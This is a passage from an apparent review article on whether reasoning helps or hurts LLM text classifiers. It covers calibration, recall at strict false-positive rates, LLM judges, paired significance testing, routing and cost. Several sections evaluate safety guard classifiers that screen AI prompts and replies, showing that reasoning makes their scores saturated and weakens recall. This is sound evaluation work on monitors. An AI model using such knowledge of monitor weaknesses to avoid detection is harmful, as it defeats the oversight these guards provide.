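This is an average over all possible reasonings, weighted by how likely each one is. In practice the model writes only one, so the score is p(*y* | *x*, *z*) for that *z*. By the time the model gives its answer, the reasoning usually supports one label, so the score is close to 0 or 1. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) draws the same distinction between uncertainty about a question and uncertainty given a particular reasoning.

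Suppose 95% of the chains of thought a model could produce about message A conclude that it is harmful, compared with 55% for message B, and that each chain ends with a score close to 0 or 1. Averaged over many chains, the scores would be about 0.95 for A and 0.55 for B, which ranks A above B. But if the model reasons only once about each message, there is a 52% chance that both score close to 1, and the operator then can't tell which is the borderline case.

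Averaging several samples restores some of the ranking. If the model reasons five times about each message and the operator flags only unanimous cases, the operator flags A 77% of the time and B 5%. This is self-consistency with the share of votes kept as a score. It takes five times as much compute as a single sample and allows only six different scores. A finer ranking needs many more samples, about 100 to estimate B's probability with a standard error of 5 points.

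Direct prediction doesn't calculate this average, and its probability may be quite different. But that probability doesn't depend on a single written argument, so borderline messages are more likely to get middling scores.

Other studies also find that the probability of the final answer hides uncertainty. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) notes that this probability can be heavily saturated after long reasoning, and for Gemini 3 Flash and a large Qwen model it instead used readings taken before the final answer. In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), token probabilities implied more than 80% confidence whether the answer was right or wrong. The vote share among five samples varied more, from 0.14 to 0.75, but was only a limited guide to accuracy. *SelfReflect* (2025) also recommends repeated sampling to reveal the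 range of answers a model might give.

An option that needs less computation is to use the probabilities of all the tokens in a single output, including the reasoning. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that this substantially improved confidence estimates on mathematical questions, because small differences in probability added up over the text. This method may not work as well for classification, where a model can write a fluent argument for either label.

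Averaging also can't help much if every chain of reasoning reaches the same label. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) studied guards, which are classifiers that screen an AI system's prompts and replies. Resampling a guard's reasoning and taking a majority vote changed its verdict on only about 5% of inputs. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) found that two independent chains of reasoning about the same text led to different verdicts 2.5% of the time. At that rate, at most about 14% of texts can have 10% or more of their chains disagree with the majority.

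For the other texts, the average would stay close to 0 or 1. The sum over reasonings therefore explains only part of this guard's extreme scores, since most of its verdicts seem not to depend on which reasoning it generates. Averaging could still help if many of the false alarms are among the disputed texts.

Recall at a fixed false positive rate depends only on the order of the scores, so extreme scores do no harm by themselves. Scores of 0.9999 and 0.999 would work as well as 0.9 and 0.6 if the order were right. The loss must come from ties or from poor ordering among the highest scores. Some ties may be due to rounding, because Na ran the second study in a low-precision number format that rounds any probability above about 0.998 to 1. Storing the scores more precisely might recover a little of the ranking.

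### Recall when false alarms must be rare

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi et al., 2025) compares reasoning with direct prediction on two tasks. In safety detection, which has nine test sets, the model decides whether a prompt or reply is unsafe. In hallucination detection, which has six, it decides whether an answer is supported by the documents supplied with the question.

They tested five ordinary models and three reasoning models zero-shot on both tasks. They turned off reasoning in the reasoning models by inserting an empty thinking block. They also tested three models with extra training (fine-tuning) for one of the tasks. The score was the probability of the "unsafe" or "hallucinated" label, measured after any reasoning. The table shows some of the averages, in percent.

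| Task and model | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, reasoning | Recall at 1% false positives, direct | Recall at 1% false positives, reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Safety, Llama 3 8B (fine-tuned) | 76.9 | 80.6 | 40.0 | 13.8 |
| Safety, Qwen2.5 32B | 80.5 | 81.8 | 36.1 | 24.1 |
| Safety, QwQ-32B | 80.4 | 80.6 | 31.7 | 8.1 |
| Hallucination, Lynx 8B (fine-tuned) | 71.9 | 83.0 | 46.5 | 35.4 |
| Hallucination, QwQ-32B | 81.4 | 85.8 | 51.8 | 39.2 |
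| Hallucination, K2-Think | 83.1 | 85.7 | 54.4 | 53.3 |

Reasoning raised average accuracy in 16 of the 19 combinations of model and task, but it lowered average recall at a 1% false positive rate in all 19. The drop in recall varied a lot, and was almost zero for K2-Think on hallucinations.

The gap narrows as the operator accepts more false alarms. On hallucinations, Lynx 8B's recall was about the same with and without reasoning at a 3% false positive rate, and slightly higher with reasoning at 5%. On safety, the fine-tuned Llama model's recall at 5% was still much lower with reasoning (46.0%) than without it (62.6%).

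On safety, even the gain in accuracy may come more from the threshold than from better judgment. AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe item scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, doesn't depend on a threshold. Reasoning lowered the fine-tuned Llama model's AUROC from 0.884 to 0.855, so the overall ranking got worse while accuracy rose. On one of the test sets, OpenAI Moderation, direct prediction had an accuracy of only 66.6% despite an AUROC of 0.950. A higher threshold would probably have corrected many of those errors without any reasoning. In hallucination detection, by contrast, reasoning raised QwQ's AUROC from 0.889 to 0.921, so the overall ranking improved, though not among the highest scores.

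Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss of recall to overconfidence. With reasoning, most of the fine-tuned Llama model's safety scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9, including the wrong ones. Without reasoning, many were between 0.3 and 0.7. The researchers also read the score after cutting the reasoning off at each token. For one harmless message, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99% as the reasoning went on.

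The average score of all the false alarms rose in the same way, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because a false alarm is a harmless item whose score ended above 0.5, and choosing only those items selects for scores that rose. Following all the harmless items from the start would show how often reasoning raises a score and how often it lowers one. Reasoning did both in one comparison, correcting 705 of the 1,095 false alarms that Llama 8B had raised without reasoning and adding 63 new ones.

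One exception to the main result was CovidQA, a set of questions about Covid-19, where QwQ's recall at 1% false positives was 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without. With reasoning, QwQ flagged only 2.4% of the sound answers at the ordinary threshold, so few false alarms had to be removed to reach 1%. Chegini and colleagues changed "can hurt recall" in the study's title to "hurts recall" for the 2026 conference version, but "can hurt" fits the results on individual test sets better.

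Na's first study found a similar gap between two guards. At a 1% false positive rate, recall was 44.8% for a small direct classifier and 10.1% for a guard that reasons. The guards were different kinds of model, so the gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone. When Na trained the same Llama model with and without reasoning, both versions had an F1 score of about 81.4, but the study doesn't report their recall at a 1% false positive rate. The experiments by Chegini and colleagues are better evidence because they tested the same model with and without reasoning.

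### Stated confidence and combined scores

An operator who can't see token probabilities can prompt the model to output a confidence score from 0 to 100. Chegini and colleagues tried this with QwQ on the safety sets. The table shows QwQ's average recall at 1% false positives.

| Source of the score | Direct (%) | Reasoning (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Token probabilities | 30.6 | 16.8 |
| Stated confidence | 10.0 | 15.5 |

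Reasoning made token scores worse but improved stated confidence scores. Even so, recall using stated confidence was zero on five of the nine datasets without reasoning and on four with it. Chegini and colleagues suggest that this happens because models use too few distinct numbers, which creates ties. If hundreds of harmless messages share a confidence of 95 with the harmful ones, no threshold can separate them.

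Recall also depends on the prompt. QwQ's token scores with reasoning gave a recall of 16.8% here but 8.1% in the main experiment, which used a different prompt. Telling the model to answer "unsafe" only if at least 90% certain raised its recall on ToxicChat, a set of chatbot prompts, from 21.5% to 40.1%, though direct prediction still did better overall.

As a remedy, Chegini and colleagues prefer averaging the direct score and the reasoning score. If the reasoning score is always near 0 or 1, the average ranks everything that reasoning flagged above everything it didn't, and the direct score orders the items within each group. In the invented example, if the two classifiers made their errors independently, both would flag about 76 harmful messages and only 50 harmless ones. Real errors overlap because some messages are hard to classify in both modes, so the gain should be smaller.

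On CovidQA, averaging the reasoning and direct scores raised QwQ's recall to 79.2%, above either mode alone. Averaging helped less on safety, where the combined score beat direct prediction by at most 1.3 points for three of the five ordinary models and fell short by 1.7 and 3.1 points for the other two. Averaging adds little when the reasoning score contains little information beyond what is in the direct score.

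### Is a reasoning model overconfident?

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Researchers often measure calibration with expected calibration error (ECE). They group answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size.

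A classifier can be well calibrated and still rank messages poorly. In the invented example, about 1% of the messages are harmful, so a classifier that gave every message a score of just under 0.01 would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell harmful messages from harmless ones. Reasoning could therefore improve calibration and still lower recall at a strict threshold.

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary counterparts on six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for its ordinary counterpart, although their accuracy was almost the same. The ordinary model placed more than 80% of its answers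 in two confidence bands, around 85% and 95%. Yoon and colleagues attribute the better calibration to the way reasoning models consider alternatives and backtrack, and found that calibration got worse when they removed this behavior.

This study compares long, self-questioning reasoning with a plainer kind. It doesn't compare reasoning with direct prediction, because the ordinary models also had to reason step by step before stating their confidence. The comparison between Qwen3 with thinking mode on and off should be the most informative, but the main results for Qwen3 with thinking on are identical to those for QwQ, a different model, in all 16 columns. One set of figures is probably a copy of the other, so the Qwen3 comparison is unreliable until someone checks it.

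Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, reached the opposite conclusion. They asked models to predict the confidence ratings of 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which rates its confidence in findings as low, medium, high or very high. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose levels that were on average 6% too high without thinking and 21.3% too high with a thinking budget of 384 tokens. On a second task, predicting how sure experts are that various substances cause cancer, the excess grew from 15.6% to 35.6%.

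Accuracy on the climate statements rose from 41.7% without thinking to 45.0% with a small thinking budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum budget. With 300 statements, the standard error of each figure is almost 3 points, so the early gain could be due to chance. On the cancer task, accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as thinking was turned on.

Lacombe and colleagues use "calibration" for a classification task with four labels. The model predicts how confident the experts were, not how likely its own answer is to be right. A model could label every statement "very high confidence" while being very unsure of its answers. The study is good evidence that reasoning can shift a classifier towards certain labels, as it did with sarcasm, but it doesn't contradict Yoon and colleagues.

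*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) argues that reasoning budgets induce overconfidence, which it defines as average confidence minus accuracy, for budgets from zero to about 2,048 tokens. *CALIBER* (2026) distinguishes confidence before reasoning, which estimates whether the model is likely to solve a problem, from confidence afterwards, which estimates whether its answer is correct. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on a separate target for each gave it less than half the expected calibration error (ECE) of the best single-estimate method on a mathematics test.

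The results for QwQ on safety suggest that both sides may be partly right. Reasoning can improve the confidence a model states in words while making the probability of its label token less reliable. Developers therefore need to test how reasoning affects calibration on the kind of score their system will use.

### Models used as judges

Developers often use a language model as a judge, for example to rate a chatbot's replies from 1 to 9. *TrustJudge* (2025) explains that the usual method, taking the most likely rating, discards information. Suppose a judge gives each of two replies a 60% chance of a 7, with the remaining 40% on an 8 for the first reply and on a 3 for the second. The most likely rating is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.4 and 5.4.

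*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested four LLM judges on pairs of replies for which people had picked the better one. Averaging a judge's possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, beat taking its most likely rating in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o rated replies separately, the most likely ratings were tied on 17% of the pairs in one test, and the average picked the better reply in 72% of those ties.

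Reasoning made the ratings less spread out. When GPT-4o rated each reply separately, the standard deviation of its ratings was about 0.8 points on the nine-point scale without reasoning and 0.3 with it. The spread was smaller with reasoning in all 12 reported comparisons, which covered GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B.

This most affected the method that averages ratings over the whole distribution. On one test, removing the reasoning raised Llama's accuracy from 72.7% to 79.3% with average ratings, but only from 69.6% to 72.2% with the most likely rating. With average ratings, judges did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons. Wang and colleagues think the smaller models lose information because they commit to one line of reasoning, the same explanation as for the safety filters. Each judge wrote only one explanation per judgment, so these tests don't show whether averaging over several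 would have recovered the loss.

Reasoning helped the smaller judges when they had to name the better of two replies instead of rating them. The accuracy of Prometheus 2 7B, a model trained as a judge, fell from 75.4% to 33.4% on one test when it had to choose without reasoning. Comparing two long texts in one step may be too hard for a small model, so the benefit of reasoning outweighs the loss of detail in its scores. GPT-4o's results were mixed, and it did slightly better without reasoning on the larger test.

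Another way to keep the detail is to combine several judges. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) merged the judges' full distributions before calculating a final score, with weights that depended on the item. The combined scores matched the reference ratings better than the best single judge did in 12 of 16 tests, though the average gain was small, at 0.04 on a correlation scale from −1 to 1.

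## How can one decide whether a classifier should reason, and how much?

The most reliable way to decide is to run one model on the same labelled items with reasoning off and on, then count how many labels reasoning corrects and how many it makes wrong. A few hundred items can reveal a five-point loss in accuracy, but detecting a loss of one or two points takes thousands. If reasoning helps, a classifier can often get much of the gain with less computation by reasoning only about the items it is unsure of, though current methods often choose those items badly.

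### A paired test

A fair comparison changes only the reasoning setting and keeps the model, items, label definitions and answer format the same. The items should resemble those the classifier will label in use. Checking how many reasoning tokens the model used also helps, because some models reason without being asked.

Suppose a test on 1,000 items gives these invented results.

| | Right with reasoning | Wrong with reasoning |
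|---|---:|---:|
| Right without reasoning | 860 | 40 |
| Wrong without reasoning | 25 | 75 |

Accuracy is 90.0% without reasoning and 88.5% with it, a loss of 1.5 points. On 935 items, both settings were right or both were wrong, so only the other 65 can show which setting is better. If reasoning made no difference overall, each of those 65 would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

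χ² = (40 − 25)² / (40 + 25) = 3.46.

A fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about 6% of the time (p ≈ 0.06). The usual threshold is 5%, which requires a test statistic of at least 3.84, so the test doesn't establish a loss. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising in chatbot replies, uses a slightly stricter version that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. Here that gives a statistic of 3.02 (p ≈ 0.08).

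The result doesn't show that reasoning is harmless either, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 3.1 points to a gain of 0.1. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which ran such tests on 400 items, advises readers to treat a non-significant difference as "no evidence of effect" at that sample size rather than "no effect".

A larger sample would settle the question. The number of items needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real loss is about

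n = (1.96√*p* + 0.84√(*p* − *d*²))² / *d*²,

where *p* is the share of items that change between right and wrong, and *d* is the net loss. With the rates above (*p* = 0.065 and *d* = 0.015), this gives about 2,270 items. For a net loss of 5 points with 11% of items changing, 340 would do.

A tester who treated the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of items would need about 6,700 items to detect the 1.5-point loss. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that analyzing results as pairs cut the required number of items in all 40 leaderboard comparisons it examined, by a median factor of 2.15. The tester should choose the number of items in advance, because checking after every batch and stopping as soon as p falls below 0.05 makes a false positive much more likely.

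**Unreadable outputs** need a separate count. If 12 of the 40 spoiled items had no readable label, reasoning led to a wrong judgment on only 28, against 25 repairs, for a net loss of 3. A higher output limit might fix the other 12. OpenAI recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when first testing its reasoning models, because a model that reaches the limit may return no visible answer.

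Repeated runs show how much of the difference is noise. *Prompting Science Report 2* found that chain-of-thought can make answers more variable, so a model sometimes misses questions it would otherwise get right. Running the classifier twice with reasoning off gives a baseline for this noise. If 50 items change between right and wrong across those two runs, most of the 65 changes in the example may be noise.

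Five runs on 1,000 items don't count as 5,000 independent items, though, because the same texts recur. It is better to average the runs for each item and then bootstrap. The tester draws 1,000 items at random with replacement, calculates the difference between the settings, and repeats this thousands of times to see how much the difference varies. Bootstrapping also works for macro-F1 and for recall at a chosen threshold, which McNemar's test doesn't cover.

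Testing more settings makes it more likely that one will look better by chance. The Holm procedure, which *LLMAdBench* uses, corrects for this. With five comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/5, the next below 0.05/4, and so on until one fails. The winning setting also needs a test on fresh items. *Large Decision Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a training method on data that had played no part in its design, and the gains were only 52% to 62% as large as on the development data.

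### Instructions, examples and the reasoning setting

Clearer label definitions are the easiest improvement to make. Carefully written instructions helped on financial tasks where reasoning did not, and labelled examples raised some sentiment scores far more than reasoning did. The items on which the two settings disagree can show which definitions are unclear. If ten of the 65 depend on whether a complaint about delivery counts as a complaint about the product, adding one sentence to the prompt may correct them all.

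The next option is to turn reasoning off or down, which is roughly what the three large developers recommend for classification. OpenAI lists classification among the common uses of its "none" setting, which is meant for tasks where speed is critical and reasoning doesn't help. For GPT-5.5, it suggests trying "low" first. Anthropic's *Effort* recommends Claude Haiku 5.5 for high-volume classification, with low effort for simple requests. It also warns that maximum effort on an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, can cause overthinking on some tasks that need less intelligence or a fixed output format. Google's *Gemini thinking* recommends minimal or low thinking, whereas its earlier guidance said thinking could be off.

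This advice is a reasonable starting point but mainly concerns speed and cost. Anthropic tells users of its newest models to compare effort levels on their own tests instead of keeping their settings from an earlier model.

Many of the newest models don't allow reasoning to be turned off. GPT-6.2 Astra rejects the "none" setting, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 always have adaptive thinking on, and the lowest level for Gemini 3.8 Flash is "low". For these models, the paired test can only compare less reasoning with more.

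Adaptive thinking also lets Claude skip reasoning on some items, as Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains. Comparing results on the items it reasoned about with results on the others would be misleading, because it tends to reason about the harder ones.

Chen and colleagues recently measured how turning reasoning off affects accuracy. They compared reasoning with single-pass answers, in which the model reads the text and the program takes the most probable option letter. The table shows accuracy in percent, first without reasoning and then with it.

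| Test set | Qwen3.5 9B | Qwen3.8 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 13 public tasks | 73.7 → 76.1 | 74.4 → 72.8 | 77.8 → 77.0 |
| Four workflows | 63.5 → 72.2 | 72.0 → 75.2 | 75.0 → 74.8 |
| Multiple choice, eight sources | 66.2 → 75.0 | 75.4 → 80.6 | 77.8 → 82.2 |
| Human labels, eight further sources | 69.4 → 76.3 | 73.2 → 76.0 | 79.2 → 80.9 |

Reasoning helped in nine of the 12 comparisons, and the losses in the other three were small. The same model could gain five points on one test set and lose almost two on another, so results from another task are a poor substitute for testing on one's own. In a separate analysis, the largest gains came from comparing dates and numbers, where accuracy rose from 56–66% to at least 98%. Reasoning sometimes hurt when the model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

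### Shorter reasoning

One can prompt a model to reason less. Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues tested this in *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), which combines simple questions with hard reasoning problems. On the simple questions, telling Qwen3 models not to overthink cut their reasoning by 23% without changing accuracy, while "Let's think step-by-step" made it 10% longer. But Anthropic reports that telling Claude Haiku 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2 to answer without deliberating doesn't reliably reduce thinking, and recommends lowering the effort setting instead.

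Each irrelevant option that Aggarwal and colleagues added to a multiple-choice question made the reasoning about 42 tokens longer. This may matter for a classifier with many labels, though few of these questions resemble text classification.

Developers can also train a model to reason less. AdaptThink, which rewards short reasoning as well as correct answers, cut a small model's reasoning on simple questions by 82%, with a loss of 0.7 points. The reduction was only 37% outside mathematics.

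Brief reasoning seems unlikely to restore accuracy in classification, since short reasoning usually scored below long reasoning on financial news.

### Stopping partway through

*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, from October 2026, compares three ways to limit reasoning. Its experiments cover six models on mathematics, science and programming, so the results apply to classification only by analogy.

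The study measured overthinking with step-wise truncation. Each model wrote 16 chains of thought per question. The researchers divided each chain into steps averaging roughly 256 tokens, cut it before the first step and after every later one, and had the model answer 16 times from each cut. They then found the earliest cut with the highest accuracy, *k**, and compared it with the end of the chain, *n*:

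overthinking ratio = 1 − L(*k**) / L(*n*)

accuracy degradation = P(*k**) − P(*n*).

L is the number of reasoning tokens up to a cut, and P is the share of the 16 answers that were right. If accuracy peaks at 90% after 3,000 tokens and ends at 80% after 8,000, the overthinking ratio is 62.5% and the degradation is 10 percentage points.

On average, 64.3% of the reasoning came after the best point to cut it off, and accuracy fell by 9.03 points between that point and the end. The loss was 1.83 points on MATH problems and 16.98 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

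Lucky answers inflate this measure of overthinking too. If a model had a 50% chance of answering correctly at each of 32 cuts, the best cut would score about 75% by luck, and the method would record a 25-point loss.

The researchers then calculated how well each way of limiting reasoning could work if it always made the best choice. Full reasoning scored 72.3%.

| What the method chooses | Highest possible accuracy | Reasoning budget needed to match full reasoning |
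|---|---:|---:|
| Whether to reason, for each question | 73% | 71.4% |
| A token limit, for each question | 76% | 35.0% |
| Where to stop, for each chain | 81% | 14.2% |

The 81% probably includes some of the same luck. The study also tested one public method of each kind, and all three fell short of these limits.

Choosing whether to reason adds less than a point here, probably because direct answers to hard mathematics and science questions are rarely better than reasoned ones. It could add more in classification. In the invented test of 1,000 items, always choosing the better of the direct and reasoned answers would keep the 25 corrections that reasoning makes and avoid the 40 errors it introduces, for an accuracy of 92.5%.

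Early stopping can save computation. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* found that most models had reached their final answer on half the questions by 40% to 60% of the way through their reasoning. But the simple stopping rules that Caldarella and colleagues tried lowered accuracy. If a classifier usually has the right label before it reasons, skipping the reasoning is simpler than working out when to stop it.

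Stopping the reasoning partway is also hard with commercial models, which hide it. Google warns that if a model reaches its output limit while reasoning, it returns a cut-off or empty answer, and the user still pays for the tokens.

### Reasoning only about uncertain items

A router sends some items to reasoning and accepts the direct answer for the rest. Chen and colleagues used the gap between the log probabilities of the two most likely labels:

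margin = log p(top label) − log p(second label).

Two labels with probabilities of 90% and 10% have a log-probability margin of 2.2, while probabilities of 55% and 45% give a margin of 0.2. The threshold was set so that the least certain 30% of validation items went to reasoning.

On the development data, the router recovered a median of 92% of the accuracy gain from reasoning while generating 27% to 58% of the tokens. Using reasoning on the same share of items, chosen at random, recovered only 20% to 35% of the gain. On the human-labelled tasks from eight further sources, the router needed 52% to 80% of the tokens.

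The router did not always raise accuracy. On those human-labelled tasks, it raised Qwen3.5 9B from 74.9% to 76.4%, about the same as reasoning every time, but lowered Qwen3.8 27B from 77.0% to 76.4%. On the 13 public tasks, where reasoning hurt the 27B model, routing lowered its accuracy by 1.7 points. (These models had extra training in answering directly, so their starting accuracy is higher than in the earlier table.) A small margin suggests that the direct answer may be wrong, but not that reasoning would do better.

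Routing works best when reasoning corrects far more labels than it makes wrong. In *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models* (2026), a router sent 364 of 512 questions to reasoning. Reasoning corrected 149 wrong answers and made 10 correct ones wrong, which raised the total correct from 311 to 450. The study's tasks include logic problems, on which chain-of-thought usually helps.

Confidence can also be a poor guide to which answers are right. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns labels with probabilities, on 18 tasks. Labels with at least 90% confidence were 81.5% accurate on the median task, below the minimum of 85% that the researchers hoped for. These labels covered 37.6% of the items. On a test of empathy, Jev's confidence was at least 90% for 78% of items, but only 38.3% of those labels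 were right.

Reasoning may not help with items that are uncertain because the text or the labelling rules are ambiguous. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) compared a direct model with a reasoning model on 1,405 e-commerce labelling items and sorted the items into three groups.

| Where the router sends the items | Items | Direct (%) | Reasoning (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct model | 570 | 76.7 | 78.6 |
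| Reasoning model | 530 | 75.1 | 79.6 |
| Human reviewer | 305 | 39.7 | 33.8 |
| All items | 1,405 | 68.0 | 69.3 |

The reasoning model scored 5.9 points lower on the ambiguous items meant for human review, and both models failed on half of them. Across all items, picking the better model's answer each time would have scored 79.1%. These figures imply that reasoning corrected about 156 labels and made about 138 correct ones wrong. McNemar's test statistic for that split is 1.1 (p ≈ 0.3), so the overall gain of 1.3 points could easily be due to chance.

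*Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) gives a rule with three choices: accept the first model's prediction, run a better model that uses more compute, or decline to answer and take a fixed penalty. Running the better model is worthwhile only if it reduces the expected error by more than the penalty assigned to the extra compute. If informed people would split evenly between two labels, even a perfect model would match only half of them, so running the better model wouldn't help. The rule assumes that the better model outputs the true probabilities, which is too optimistic for a reasoning model that sometimes changes correct labels to wrong ones.

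A developer might instead ask the model whether it needs to reason. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) tested this on models that judge chatbot replies, and the models chose to reason about nearly everything. A router trained on examples of when reasoning helped gave a better balance of accuracy and cost.

Trained routers also make many poor choices. Aggarwal and colleagues tested a public router that sorts questions into simple and complex, using Qwen3 models.

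| Method | Simple questions (%) | Reasoning tokens per simple question | Hard problems (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Never think | 94.5 | 0 | 13.7 |
| Always think | 97.0 | 1,544 | 45.9 |
| Router | 95.9 | 876 | 41.7 |

The router kept most of the gain on hard problems but still used more than half the usual reasoning on simple ones. The study describes that reasoning as largely wasted, although it raised accuracy on the simple questions by 2.5 points. The study's main score gives no credit for a right answer that takes 1,000 reasoning tokens or more, which suits a user who cares a lot about speed but not one who can wait.

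Newer Claude and Gemini models set how much they reason for each request. Aggarwal and colleagues found that the models of 2025 did this badly. They reasoned longer on questions with numerical answers, even when the answer was a simple fact, and this usually didn't improve accuracy. A comparable test on text classification with the models of late 2026 would be very useful.

### Voting and extra training

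Voting over several chains of thought multiplies the compute spent on reasoning, so it makes sense only when single runs often disagree. Chen and colleagues took a majority vote over four chains from Qwen3.8 27B and scored 85.1% on human-labelled validation tasks, compared with 79.3% for single-pass answers. They don't compare the vote with four direct answers or a single chain on those tasks, so the gain from voting alone is unclear. Where false alarms must be rare, Chegini and colleagues had some success averaging one direct score with one reasoning score, which takes less compute.

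Training a model to classify in a single pass takes more compute at the start, but each later label can then take very little. Chen and colleagues had a reasoning model write new classification tasks and answer each one four times. They then trained other models to match the votes in a single pass, without showing them the reasoning, alongside ordinary labelled data. If three of the four answers were "urgent", these models learned to give that label a probability of 75%.

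| Model | Direct, before training (%) | Direct, after training (%) | Reasoning, no extra training (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 69.4 | 74.9 | 76.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 73.2 | 77.0 | 76.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 79.2 | 80.2 | 80.9 |

These scores are for the human-labelled tasks from eight further sources. Training brought the scores for direct answers close to those for reasoning, or slightly above them for the 27B model. Reasoning still led by at least 17 points on a separate test with newly invented decision rules. Other language models wrote and checked that test's labels, which may have favoured reasoning.

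A much smaller model can be enough when the task never changes. Laya, a classifier with 0.4 billion parameters, scored 76.2% on the four workflows after training on similar examples, while Qwen3.8 27B with reasoning scored 75.2%. On the eight human-labelled sources, Laya scored only 51.6%. Its workflow score also needs cautious interpretation, because another language model supplied the labels and reproduced only 73.5% of them when asked again. A small model trained on such labels may partly learn that model's labelling patterns.

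### Price, delay and explanations

Chen and colleagues timed Gemma 4 31B on two H100 processors. The median time was 0.04 seconds for a direct label and 7.4 seconds for a label with reasoning. A million labels would take about 13 GPU-hours without reasoning and 706 with it. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, reasoning adds about $2,080 per million labels. Reasoning scored 0.7 points higher than the trained direct model, which amounts to 7,000 more correct labels per million, at about 30 cents each.

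The expense of reasoning is easy to justify if a wrong label means a missed medical emergency, but hard to justify if it only puts a news story in the wrong folder. The delay matters in a live chat but hardly at all in an overnight job.

Some users want a classifier to reason because they need an explanation that a person can check. Commercial models are a poor source of such explanations because OpenAI hides the reasoning tokens, and Anthropic and Google show at most a summary, though all three charge for the full reasoning. Even visible reasoning may leave out what determined the label.

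A cheaper approach is to prompt the model to give the label first, then quote the words in the text that support it. A reviewer can compare the quotes with the original to decide whether the label is right, but the quotes can't show how the model chose it. If people review only disputed or high-stakes items, the system can write explanations for just those items.
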